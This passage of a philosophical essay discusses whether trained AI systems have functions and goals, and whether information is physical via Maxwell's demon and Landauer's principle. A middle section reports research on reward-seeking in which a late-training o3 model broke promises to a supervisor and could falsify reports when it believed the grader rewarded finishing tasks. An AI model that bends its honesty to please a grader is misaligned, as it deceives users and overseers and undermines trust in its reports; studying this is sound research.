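A network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that fix how strongly each element influences others. A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. If the text is the opening of *Anna Karenina*, cut off after "unhappy in its own", the network gives some probability p to the actual next word, "way". Its error is L = −log₂ p, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of 2.3 bits and a probability of 0.8 gives only 0.3. A procedure called gradient descent then changes every weight w slightly:

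new w = w − η ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. Each weight moves in the direction that lowers the error. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the system's answers instead of giving it correct ones to copy, and the weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader may be a program that tests computer code, or a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

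### Training as a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training determines functions much as natural selection does. Traits that raise fitness tend to persist, and so do arrangements of weights that reduce error. An arrangement's function is whatever it did to reduce error.

Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate program could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered this activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. On the selection view, these internal states plausibly have the function of tracking the squares, because tracking them helped the model predict moves. If so, a state that marks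 an empty square as black is wrong, even though nobody designed it to track anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that training differs from evolution in an important way, since mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower error. They think this does not matter, because both processes establish a difference between normal and abnormal performance. They seem right, since a theory of selected functions is about why a trait persists, not how it first arose.

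A more serious difference is that gradient descent usually works on one network, while Garson's theory requires a trait to outlast or outreproduce others in its population. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change *would* affect the error, so it does not need one variant to have already done better than another.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the system tries different answers and the successful ones become more common. For some simple learning rules, the resemblance is exact. Evolutionary theorists describe how selection changes a population with the replicator equation:

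dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

In biology, the replicator equation uses xᵢ for the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ for that type's fitness and f̄ for the average fitness. In learning, xᵢ is the probability of choosing action i and fᵢ is that action's expected reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, which shows that a rule called Cross learning turns into the replicator equation as the learning steps become very small. This does not carry over exactly to large networks, where a change that makes one answer more likely also affects many others.

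A selectionist could also accept learning as a separate source of functions. Nicholas Shea already does, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Shea accepts that Davidson's duplicate would represent nothing at first, but thinks it could come to represent things by learning from feedback. An artificial network has no evolutionary past either, so on this theory it too could gain functions through training and come to represent things.

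### Probable answers and appropriate answers

If training history fixes what counts as success, different kinds of training should fix different standards of success. Williams (2025) draws this conclusion from Shea's theory in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, makes the model better at predicting text, and so stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations. True answers are often probable, and pre-training favours them only for that reason.

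Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard the news. A pre-trained model that continued "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still be succeeding, because that is what most people would write, but it would be failing if its task were to answer questions correctly.

Many models then go through a second stage, fine-tuning. In one common method, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings serve as rewards. Developers may ask the reviewers which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams argues that the meaning of an answer affects whether training favours it during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model can therefore have the task of giving appropriate answers, including true ones.

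The two stages do differ in this way, but the argument against pre-training also raises a difficulty for fine-tuning. Reviewers can reward only what seems appropriate to them, and the network that predicts their preferences adds its own errors. If a fluent falsehood persuades them, training will make such falsehoods more likely. Fine-tuning responds directly only to approval, which appropriate answers tend to win, just as pre-training responds directly only to probability, which tends to be high for true answers.

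### What did training select for?

The indeterminacy problem therefore also arises in practice, when artificial systems are trained. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the history of training can be described equally well as favouring doing what users want or doing what the grader rewards. The frog's history is similarly ambiguous between food and small dark things.

A follower of Neander might say that training selected for pleasing the grader, because users' wishes affected training only through the grader's scores. A follower of Millikan might reply that high scores usually went to responses that actually helped users, and that this explains why developers kept using the grader. On the design view, the goal is whatever the developers intended, so a model that pleases the grader by misleading users has failed.

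Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related goals plausible. For example, a system might aim for a high score, or for whatever would lead its developers to keep using it. Each of these aims could produce the same behaviour throughout training.

Some tendencies may spread without being what training selected for on any of these descriptions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies them with the Price equation, which biologists use to analyse how selection changes the average value of a trait. If we ignore imperfect copying, the equation is

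change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait, w is fitness, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive if the trait tends to accompany high fitness. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 60 per cent of the long answers and 40 per cent of the short ones are correct. If training reproduced only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, the covariance would be 0.05 and the average fitness 0.5. The share of long answers would rise by 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent, although the grader never rewarded length.

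On Neander's theory, length would not be a function, just as the heart's thumping is not. If a disposition to pursue some outcome spread in the same way, that outcome would not be the disposition's function either. An observer might still predict the system's behaviour very well by treating the outcome as its goal.

### The grader or the user

We can ask what a trained system is disposed to do even if its history does not settle what it was selected for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to separate the grader from the user. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here can simply be information that the model has absorbed and that affects its behaviour.

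The researchers changed these beliefs by training models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. They also kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, because a model could have imitated the behaviour described.

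At first the documents described only one party's preference, which was ambiguous because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too. So the researchers gave two copies of each model opposite stories. In one story, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and in the other, the preferences were reversed. If a copy then used the style its grader supposedly liked, it could not be doing so to please users.

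They measured the difference between the copies as

gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate if the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This scale allows for the fact that a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent cannot move much further. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version having learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

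They then tested four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The documents covered three matters of coding style, and the parties now included EU law as a control. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the rise was clear in some sets and weaker or uncertain in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, so later models do not seem to have become more responsive to authorities in general.

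In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its coding task. The researchers used the documents to tell one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and to tell the other copy the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
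| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Models that others had trained to cheat for reward also sided with the grader more than the original models did. For one style of code, the average difference in rates rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

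These results don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that suits one task earns reward only when that task comes up, but working out what the grader rewards can help with every task. Even if reasoning about the grader is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant.

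Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They also predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If so, what a system comes to pursue depends on the range of its training tasks as well as on what the grader rewards in each.

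### From a disposition to a goal

The o3 experiment separates two descriptions of a goal that both fit the earlier behaviour, much as replacing a mouse's cheese with a yellow sponge would test whether the mouse was seeking cheese or something yellow. The result does not depend on which description an observer prefers. The late model was more inclined to follow the grader than the user or the developer, at least in many coding tasks.

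This also does not look like a derived goal, since OpenAI presumably did not want a model that breaks promises in order to satisfy a grader. But departing from a designer's purpose is not enough for a genuine goal, because a faulty thermostat that overheats a room does that too. The late o3 model differs from the thermostat because it changed its behaviour, in several kinds of task, to suit new information about what the grader rewards.

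Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on its model Claude Fable 5, in which interfering with an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This suggests that explanations that mention the grader can describe a cause inside the model, and are not only a convenient way to predict its behaviour.

However, the measure does not distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as preventing further training from changing it. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a particular range of situations, not as a fixed trait. A model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. This is compatible with having a goal, since people also pursue some aims only in certain settings, but it makes it harder to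 say what goal the whole system has.

On van Hateren's theory, even a stable aim of this kind would not be enough for a genuine goal. Reward plays a role in training like that of fitness in evolution, so a model that predicts its reward has something like an internal estimate of its fitness. But the prediction guides the model's choices directly, whereas van Hateren requires the estimate to control how much the system varies at random. If that requirement is as doubtful as it seemed for animals, a reward-seeking model comes closer to having a genuine goal than his theory allows.

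Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. In 2024 they found models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions. They say the question matters for moral standing because, on one prominent view, a being can be harmed if its desires can be frustrated. A system with desires might therefore have interests of its own, though they add that harm may also require something more, such as consciousness.

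### Whether anything is at stake for the system

Defenders of the self-maintenance view can accept all these experiments and still deny that the model has a goal of its own. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that artificial "agents" only mimic agency, because an algorithm works towards a target somebody else has defined, whereas a living thing produces itself and can set its own goals.

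In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) make a related criticism from within the field, as Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its standards of success come from itself, as an organism's do. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples that people have labelled, the labels supply both the evaluation and the standard. They think large language models are in much the same position, because these models learn by imitating human text and can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal.

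The first part of this criticism seems too strong. Before acting, the o3 models sometimes write about whether an answer would pass the grader's tests, which is a kind of self-evaluation. The second part is more persuasive, because the standard in these cases is still the grader's. A cell that cannot find sugar eventually falls apart, which is the precariousness that enactivists emphasise. A language model does not decay when it gives bad answers, and people maintain the computers it runs on.

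Dispositions that earn little reward tend to disappear during training, so one could reply that something is at stake. But this is not much like the death of a cell, because the network goes on running with different weights, and its own activity was not keeping it in existence.

A better reply uses the broader version of the self-maintenance view, which also covers habits and social commitments. During training, a disposition to seek reward can sustain itself as the cocaine habit does, because it earns reward and the reward strengthens it. A defender of the view could exclude this disposition by insisting that only a living body can supply norms, but would then have to give up the view's explanation of a hunger striker's commitment.

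The objection also concerns how present systems work rather than artificial systems in general. Dennett's robot, which has to find its own energy and avoid danger, would have more at stake than a language model does. If it could also rebuild its own parts, proponents of the self-maintenance view would find it hard to deny that it had goals merely because people had made it.

Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also argues that those that use a model of their environment to search through the possible results of their actions can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. This kind of agency depends on how a system learns and chooses, so a system could have it without maintaining itself.

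The fact that programmers choose the reward does not by itself make a system's goals derived, since people did not choose to find sugar pleasant or burns painful either. It matters more whether the system still uses reward to guide what it does. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it no longer learns by reinforcement. Any case for its agency must rest on what it does during a task, such as working out which of its possible actions the grader would reward and choosing that one.

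## Whether information is physical only for a system with a goal

Physicists often repeat Rolf Landauer's remark that information is physical, by which they mean that it is tied to energy. A device that has recorded where a molecule is can use the record to do a certain amount of work, and erasing the record takes at least as much. If so, a correlation might be physically real even in a system that has no use for it. Van Hateren accepts the physics but thinks it tacitly assumes a goal, and concludes that only functional information is physical.

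### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

The connection comes from a thought experiment about the second law of thermodynamics, under which no process can keep turning heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work. Kastner (2026), in *Maxwell's Demon*, quotes the 1867 letter in which James Clerk Maxwell described an apparent exception. Two vessels of gas at the same temperature share a wall with a small hole. A "very observant and neat-fingered being" watches the molecules and opens and closes a shutter, letting only fast molecules into one vessel and only slow ones into the other. One gas gets hotter and the other colder, although the being has done no work on them. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

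In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a cylinder, surrounded by a heat bath at temperature T. His engine works in a cycle:

1. The molecule wanders through the whole cylinder.
2. The demon observes which half the molecule is in and stores the answer, which is one bit.
3. It slides a piston into the middle and attaches a weight by a cord, on the side where the moving piston will lift it.
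4. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and pushes it to the far end, raising the weight. Each collision costs the molecule a little energy, which it regains as heat from the bath.
5. The demon removes the piston, and the molecule again has the whole cylinder.

A gas of one molecule has pressure P = kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and V is the volume open to the molecule. If the demon keeps adjusting the weight so that it almost balances the pressure, the work gained as the volume grows from V₀/2 to V₀ is

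W = ∫ P dV = kT ∫ dV/V = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the main fuel of cells, releases nearly thirty times as much.

A demon that sometimes misjudges the molecule's position gains less. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing, gives the general limit, which is kT ln 2 for each bit of mutual information between the measurement and the molecule. Suppose the demon is right 90 per cent of the time, like the bacterium's receptor. Its best policy is to stop the piston when the side it believes to be occupied fills 90 per cent of the cylinder. Its average gain is then

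0.9 kT ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 kT ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 kT

This equals 0.53 kT ln 2, and the demon's record carries 0.53 bits.

### Why resetting the memory saves the second law

To keep running the engine, the demon must eventually reuse its memory. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes a memory made of a particle in one of two wells, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. Before a reset, the particle is equally likely to be in either well, so the memory's entropy is k ln 2. The reset puts the particle in the left well wherever it started, which reduces the entropy to zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy and therefore receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. The reset therefore uses at least as much work as the engine gained.

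The demon can't avoid this by first checking which well the particle is in, because it would need a second memory to store the answer and would have to reset that too.

Landauer proposed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least this much heat, and Charles Bennett later used the idea to explain why the demon fails. Szilard had blamed the measurement, but *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) points out that he assumed every measurement produces entropy. Landauer and Bennett argued that a measurement can in principle be made without producing any.

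Not everyone accepts this explanation. John Earman and John Norton rejected the use of information theory to defeat the demon. *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* defends Landauer and Bennett against them. Kastner thinks that quantum uncertainty already defeats the demon when it measures. *Minimal Energy Cost for Thermodynamic Information Processing* (2008) shows that neither measurement nor erasure must use energy by itself, since the design of the memory can shift the energy requirement from one to the other. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, grants that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but finds it useful for explaining what happens to the demon. He seems right about this, so the principle is not independent evidence for the law. Van Hateren assumes both the principle and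 the law, so his argument does not depend on this dispute.

### The anti-demon

Van Hateren imagines an anti-demon that makes the same observation as Szilard's demon and stores the same bit, but attaches the weight on the other side, so that it pulls the piston in the direction the molecule pushes it. The piston runs into the end of the cylinder, and the energy of the falling weight becomes heat. Before the next cycle, the anti-demon has to lift the weight again and reset its memory, and both require work.

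He also describes a gambling demon, which records the molecule's position but tosses a coin to decide where to put the weight. It gains work half the time and wastes work half the time, and the reset always takes work.

Van Hateren concludes that a stored bit yields work only if the demon's goal is to produce work. If the demon is a machine, the goal comes from its designer. A living demon could have its own goal of producing work, for instance if it had evolved an estimate of its fitness and could reproduce only by lifting weights.

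He makes a similar point about storing a bit. It takes work to put a memory into a specified state, but none to let heat flip it at random, and he takes a specified state to be a desired one. So the link between information and work depends on a goal in both directions. By "physical" he means having effects in the world regardless of how anyone interprets it. He thinks functional information is physical in this sense, including the information in technology that people use, but formal information is not.

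### Engines that run on information

Several laboratories have built engines of this kind. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first, described in *Information heat engine* (2010). They attached a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could rotate, and used electric fields to make the rotation resemble climbing a spiral staircase. Random jolts from the surrounding water occasionally moved the beads towards the next step up. A camera and computer checked their position every 44 milliseconds, and if they were in the right place, the computer switched the fields to stop them from falling back. The beads climbed, gaining on average 0.062 kT per cycle more than the work done on them, which was 28 per cent of what the information allowed. If the computer responded too late, the beads went down instead.

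In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski, Maisi and colleagues came closer to Szilard's design. An extra electron could be on either of two tiny metal islands, at about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. The device detected which island held the electron, quickly changed a voltage to trap it there, and then slowly changed the voltage back, absorbing heat as it did so. Over 2,944 cycles it extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. *Experimental study of mutual information in a Maxwell Demon* (2014) varied the measurement's error rate and found that a device with frequent errors should respond less strongly, like the demon that stops its piston early. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reported converting 98.5 per cent of the available information into work, give or take 1.1 percentage points.

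More recent experiments test the idea in other systems. *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) describes an engine that compresses a suspension of many particles and then extracts work as the suspension expands. *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) is about a quantum version.

The electron experiment also gives some idea of how much energy van Hateren's other demons would use. Koski and colleagues say that without the measurement, only half of the cycles would succeed and the device would consume about 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle on average. The gambling demon would use this much before counting the energy its memory requires. Successful cycles yielded about 0.9 kT ln 2, so the figures imply that a device that always responded wrongly would waste about 4 kT ln 2 per cycle.

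Van Hateren is therefore right that the same bit can lead to a gain or a loss. But in these devices, how the voltage responds to the detector determines which one occurs. The question is whether that response has to involve a goal.

### What the measurements of erasure show

Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a glass bead about 2 micrometres across, which a laser held in one of two wells. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the surrounding water so that it dragged the bead to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. Slower erasures produced less heat, and extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to Landauer's theoretical limit of 0.693 kT. Some individual runs released less heat than the limit because random jolts pushed the bead toward the chosen side, but the limit applies to the average.

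Physicists can now reach the limit to within 1 per cent, so current research focuses more on speed. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam and used machine learning to find ways to erase it quickly with less work. When the erasure lasted only one oscillation of the beam, just under a millisecond, the learned method needed about a quarter of the work of the basic one. But very fast erasure gives the beam no time to pass heat to its surroundings, which raises the minimum work. For a beam with little friction, it rises from kT ln 2 to about kT.

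These experiments measure the energy lost in sending two possible states to one. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test with electric charge in which operations that erased nothing could lose much less than kT ln 2. Random flipping need not lose energy because it doesn't send two states to one, and this explanation doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Suppose a magnetic grain in a rock may point either way, and a lightning strike leaves it pointing north whichever way it pointed before. Nobody wanted it to point north, but if it was equally likely to point either way, the surroundings must still receive at least kT ln 2 of heat on average.

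The gambling demon poses the same problem for van Hateren. Its record doesn't influence where the demon hangs the weight, so the record isn't functional, yet he agrees that resetting it requires work.

### Can, does, and does for someone

The experiments on extracting work do not directly refute van Hateren, since people designed every device to produce the effect. But a chance duplicate of Koski's apparatus, like Davidson's duplicate in the swamp, would still detect the electron, change the voltage and extract heat, even though nobody designed it. An engine also does not need anything that resembles an intelligent demon. *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) argues that the piston itself can do the demon's job.

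Van Hateren's argument seems to combine three claims that a physicist would keep apart:

| Claim about a stored bit | What makes it true | Szilard's demon | Anti-demon | Chance duplicate of the engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It can yield work | a correlation that some process could exploit | yes | yes | yes |
| It does yield work | a mechanism that responds in the right way | yes | no | yes |
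| It does so for someone | a system that has a use for the work | yes, if the demon wants work | no | no |

Whether a bit *can* yield work depends only on the correlation and the temperature. *Thermodynamics of Information* (2023) describes correlated systems as storing free energy, which is energy available for work. Petrol similarly contains usable energy even if someone pours it on the ground. The anti-demon's record is as good as the demon's, and a second demon who read it in time could use it to lift a weight. Even a record that was always wrong would do, if the second demon knew to reverse it. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) notes that an agent with false information about the molecule loses work, but that loss also depends on how the agent responds.

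The anti-demon's bit also meets van Hateren's own criterion for being physical, because it determines where the weight hangs, an effect that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. He could answer that this bit is functional too, since the anti-demon has the goal of wasting work. In that case the duplicate is the better test case, because it has no goal and its bit still lifts a weight or charges a battery.

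Du Buisson, Ehrich and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting for Maxwell's Demon in the Wild*, identify demons without asking about goals. They define a Maxwell demon as a system in which one part absorbs heat from the surroundings on average, which the flow of information between the parts makes possible. They simulated kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along filaments inside cells. With ordinary thermal noise, kinesin behaved as a conventional engine. When they added noise of about the same strength to the cargo, kinesin became a demon and moved faster. Kinesin belongs to a living cell, so van Hateren could still call its information functional, but his theory adds nothing to the explanation of how the heat flows.

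Van Hateren is right that a bit yields work *for* someone only if someone has a use for the work. This supports his distinction between functional and formal information, but not his claim that all other information is merely theoretical.

### Whether entropy and the second law also divide

Van Hateren thinks entropy, probability and the second law come in the same two kinds, because they are closely related to information. He points out that thermodynamics began as the study of useful energy in steam engines. The formal kind of entropy is still objective, in his view, because people who divide up a system in the same way will agree on its entropy. But nothing about a lifeless system requires that division, so he advises caution about applying the second law far from the conditions in which life occurs.

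Some support for this comes from physics. *What is Information?* (2016) quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who called entropy "an anthropomorphic concept" because it depends on which experiments people choose to perform. Two people who can measure and control different features of a gas may assign it different entropies.

If entropy measured only what someone knows, however, it would sometimes have the wrong value. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) gives the example of a room with a battery-powered heater that may or may not be on. After ten minutes, a person who thinks both equally likely would calculate an entropy between the cold room's and the hot room's. But the room is either cold or hot, so its thermodynamic entropy is one of those two values. This objection works better against a purely subjective view than against van Hateren's, which allows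 for objective measurements.

His argument has a different weakness, which is that what someone can measure or control depends on their instruments, and two people with the same instruments may have opposite goals. The demon and the anti-demon, for example, would agree about the entropy of the gas. Even if the value of entropy depends partly on a choice, the second law may not. *Of dice and men* (2013) argues that observers with different prior probabilities will disagree about a system's entropy, but that the law can be stated in quantities on which they agree. A hot rock cools in the same way on a lifeless moon as in a garden, so although caution about extreme conditions may be wise, the absence of goals is not a reason for it.

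### The energy cost of useless memory

A more promising way to connect physics with relevance is to ask which information is worth keeping. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered any system that a changing signal drives while it remains in contact with a heat bath. The system's state carries some information about the signal's present value (its memory, I_mem) and some about the next value (its predictive power, I_pred). They proved that the average work lost when the signal changes is

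W_lost = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

with both quantities in bits. They call the difference "nostalgia".

Suppose the signal has two equally common values and the system's state matches the present one 90 per cent of the time, so its memory is 0.53 bits. If the signal changes at one step in five, the state will match the next value only 74 per cent of the time, so its predictive power is 0.17 bits. The other 0.36 bits are nostalgia, which at room temperature wastes about 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules at each step. Nostalgia would rise to the full 0.53 bits if the signal changed half the time and fall to zero if it never changed.

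Nostalgia sets only a minimum for the total energy loss, because the system may lose more energy as it adjusts to each new value. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple models nostalgia accounts for the whole loss when the signal changes very slowly.

This result distinguishes useful from useless memory without mentioning a goal, and applies to a single molecule as much as to an animal. "Useful" means only that the memory is predictive, though, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's mutant bacterium, which swims away from food, may predict the sugar around it as well as a normal one does. A system with no memory also has no nostalgia (useless memory), so avoiding waste is not in itself a reason to keep information. Still and colleagues say only that a system must be predictive if it both has memory and is as efficient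 as possible. They expect organisms to be under pressure to be efficient because efficiency helps them reproduce.

*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) tries to derive this pressure from the second law. It argues that, among outcomes with similar energy that are equally easy to reach, those whose histories dissipated work more reliably are more likely, and that this can ultimately favour efficient, predictive structures. If this is right, such structures could arise without natural selection. But a tendency of matter to become more efficient would be only an as-if goal, like the marble's.

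### How much work an agent could extract

Still and colleagues assumed that the system does not affect the signal, whereas agents change their surroundings. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, drop this assumption. In their model, an agent repeatedly receives a percept from its environment and returns an action, and both are states of some physical carrier. It can gain work by taking in carriers whose state it can predict and returning them in a more random state, much as Szilard's demon gains work by letting a confined molecule spread out. In units of kT ln 2, the most it can gain per round is the long-run average of

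H(action | memory) − H(percept | memory)

The *work capacity* of an environment is the highest rate at which any agent could extract work there. In the special case of Szilard's engine, this limit is again the mutual information that the measurement provides.

The most efficient policy is not always the one that predicts best. In one of their examples, action 0 always leads to percept 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 at random. To predict as well as possible, an agent has to remember what it just did. But then its action is not random relative to its memory, so it can't gain any work. The most efficient agent chooses 0 at random about 71 per cent of the time and forgets its choice, which gains 0.27 kT ln 2 per round. So even if an agent's only aim is to save energy, the information worth keeping is not always the information that predicts best.

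Work capacity supports the physicist's reply to van Hateren, because it is a property of the environment and would be the same if no agent extracted work. But it does not explain why work should matter to an agent. In Fiderer and colleagues' model, any rule with a finite memory for turning percepts into actions counts as an agent, including the anti-demon's. They chose work as the quantity to maximise and leave agents with specific goals to future research.

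Physicists can therefore calculate how much energy a bit requires and how much it could provide without assuming a goal, but whether that energy matters depends on the system. A cell needs usable energy to maintain itself, so information that it can use to find energy can help it survive. If an anti-demon had to power its own repairs, it would soon break down, however accurately it recorded the molecule's position.

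## How to measure the information that matters for survival

Some birds hide food in autumn and find it months later from memory. Suppose we moved each bird to a random part of the forest. Its memories would be as detailed as before, but they would no longer match where the food was, and more of the birds would starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use this kind of intervention to measure semantic information. They disrupt the correlations between a system and its surroundings, change nothing else, and calculate how much this reduces the system's ability to stay in existence.

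### Scrambling the correlations

Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and choose a time span τ.
2. Specify how likely each combination of their states is at the start.
3. Choose a viability function V, which measures how well the system has kept itself in existence by time τ.
4. Calculate V from the actual starting point.
5. Scramble some or all of the starting correlations and calculate V again.

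A full scramble keeps the same systems and environments but pairs them at random. A partial scramble groups the environment's states and makes the system's state depend only on the group, so the system keeps its information about which group the environment is in and loses the rest.

For viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's final state:

V = −H(X at time τ) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

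The negative entropy of the final state is 0 if that state is certain, and it falls as the state becomes less predictable. Entropy is relevant because very few arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. One estimate for the bacterium *E. coli* is that the possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If we can hardly predict what state a system will be in, it is unlikely to be in one of the few living ones.

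Three quantities follow:

- The *value of information* is the actual viability minus the viability after a full scramble.
- The *amount of semantic information* is the smallest amount of mutual information that a scramble can leave while keeping viability at its actual level.
- *Semantic efficiency* is the amount of semantic information divided by the total mutual information.

### An agent that knows where its food is

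Suppose an agent's food is on the left or the right, and is red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent has stored both facts correctly, so it has 2 bits of mutual information with its environment. It goes to the side it has stored. If the food is there, the agent lives and ends up in one particular state. If not, it dies and decays into one of eight other states, all equally likely.

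With its information intact, the agent always lives, so its final state is certain and its viability is 0. If we scramble the side, it lives half the time. Its final state is then the living one with probability 1/2 and each of the dead ones with probability 1/16, which gives

H = ½ log₂ 2 + 8 × (1/16) log₂ 16 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits

| Information left after scrambling | Bits left | Viability |
| --- | --- | --- |
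| side and colour | 2 | 0 |
| side only | 1 | 0 |
| colour only | 1 | −2.5 |
| neither | 0 | −2.5 |

Scrambling the colour does not affect the agent's survival, so only 1 of the 2 bits is semantic and the agent's semantic efficiency is 0.5. The value of its information is 2.5 bits. The amount of semantic information and its value are both in bits, but they measure different things. If a dead agent could decay into 1,024 states instead of eight, the value would rise to 6 bits, but the amount would still be 1 bit.

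The method also gives a state a meaning, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its semantic content. This is what the state indicates about the environment after we scramble all the information that does not matter for survival. If the agent has stored "left" and "red", but only the food's location affects survival, the content is that the food is on the left and is equally likely to be red or blue.

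They apply the method to a slightly richer model, in which food is in one of five places in a row and the agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places. Only about 1.37 of the bits are semantic, which gives an efficiency of about 0.6. The value of the information is 22.1 bits of viability, or about 9.5 for each of the 2.32 bits.

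This last ratio compares the benefit of information with the work needed to acquire it, which is generally at least kT ln 2 per bit. In another of their examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and a system has time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit gains the system half a million joules on average. At room temperature, that is more than 10²⁶ times the minimum work needed to acquire the bit.

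### Information an agent already has and information it picks up

So far the agent has had all its information from the start, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call *stored* information. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient depends more on *observed* information, which it acquires along the way. They measure this with transfer entropy:

I(Yₜ ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ)

Transfer entropy measures how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's next state, beyond what can be predicted from the system's own present state. To find which part of this information matters for survival, researchers can leave the starting point unchanged and scramble the environment's influence on the system at each later step.

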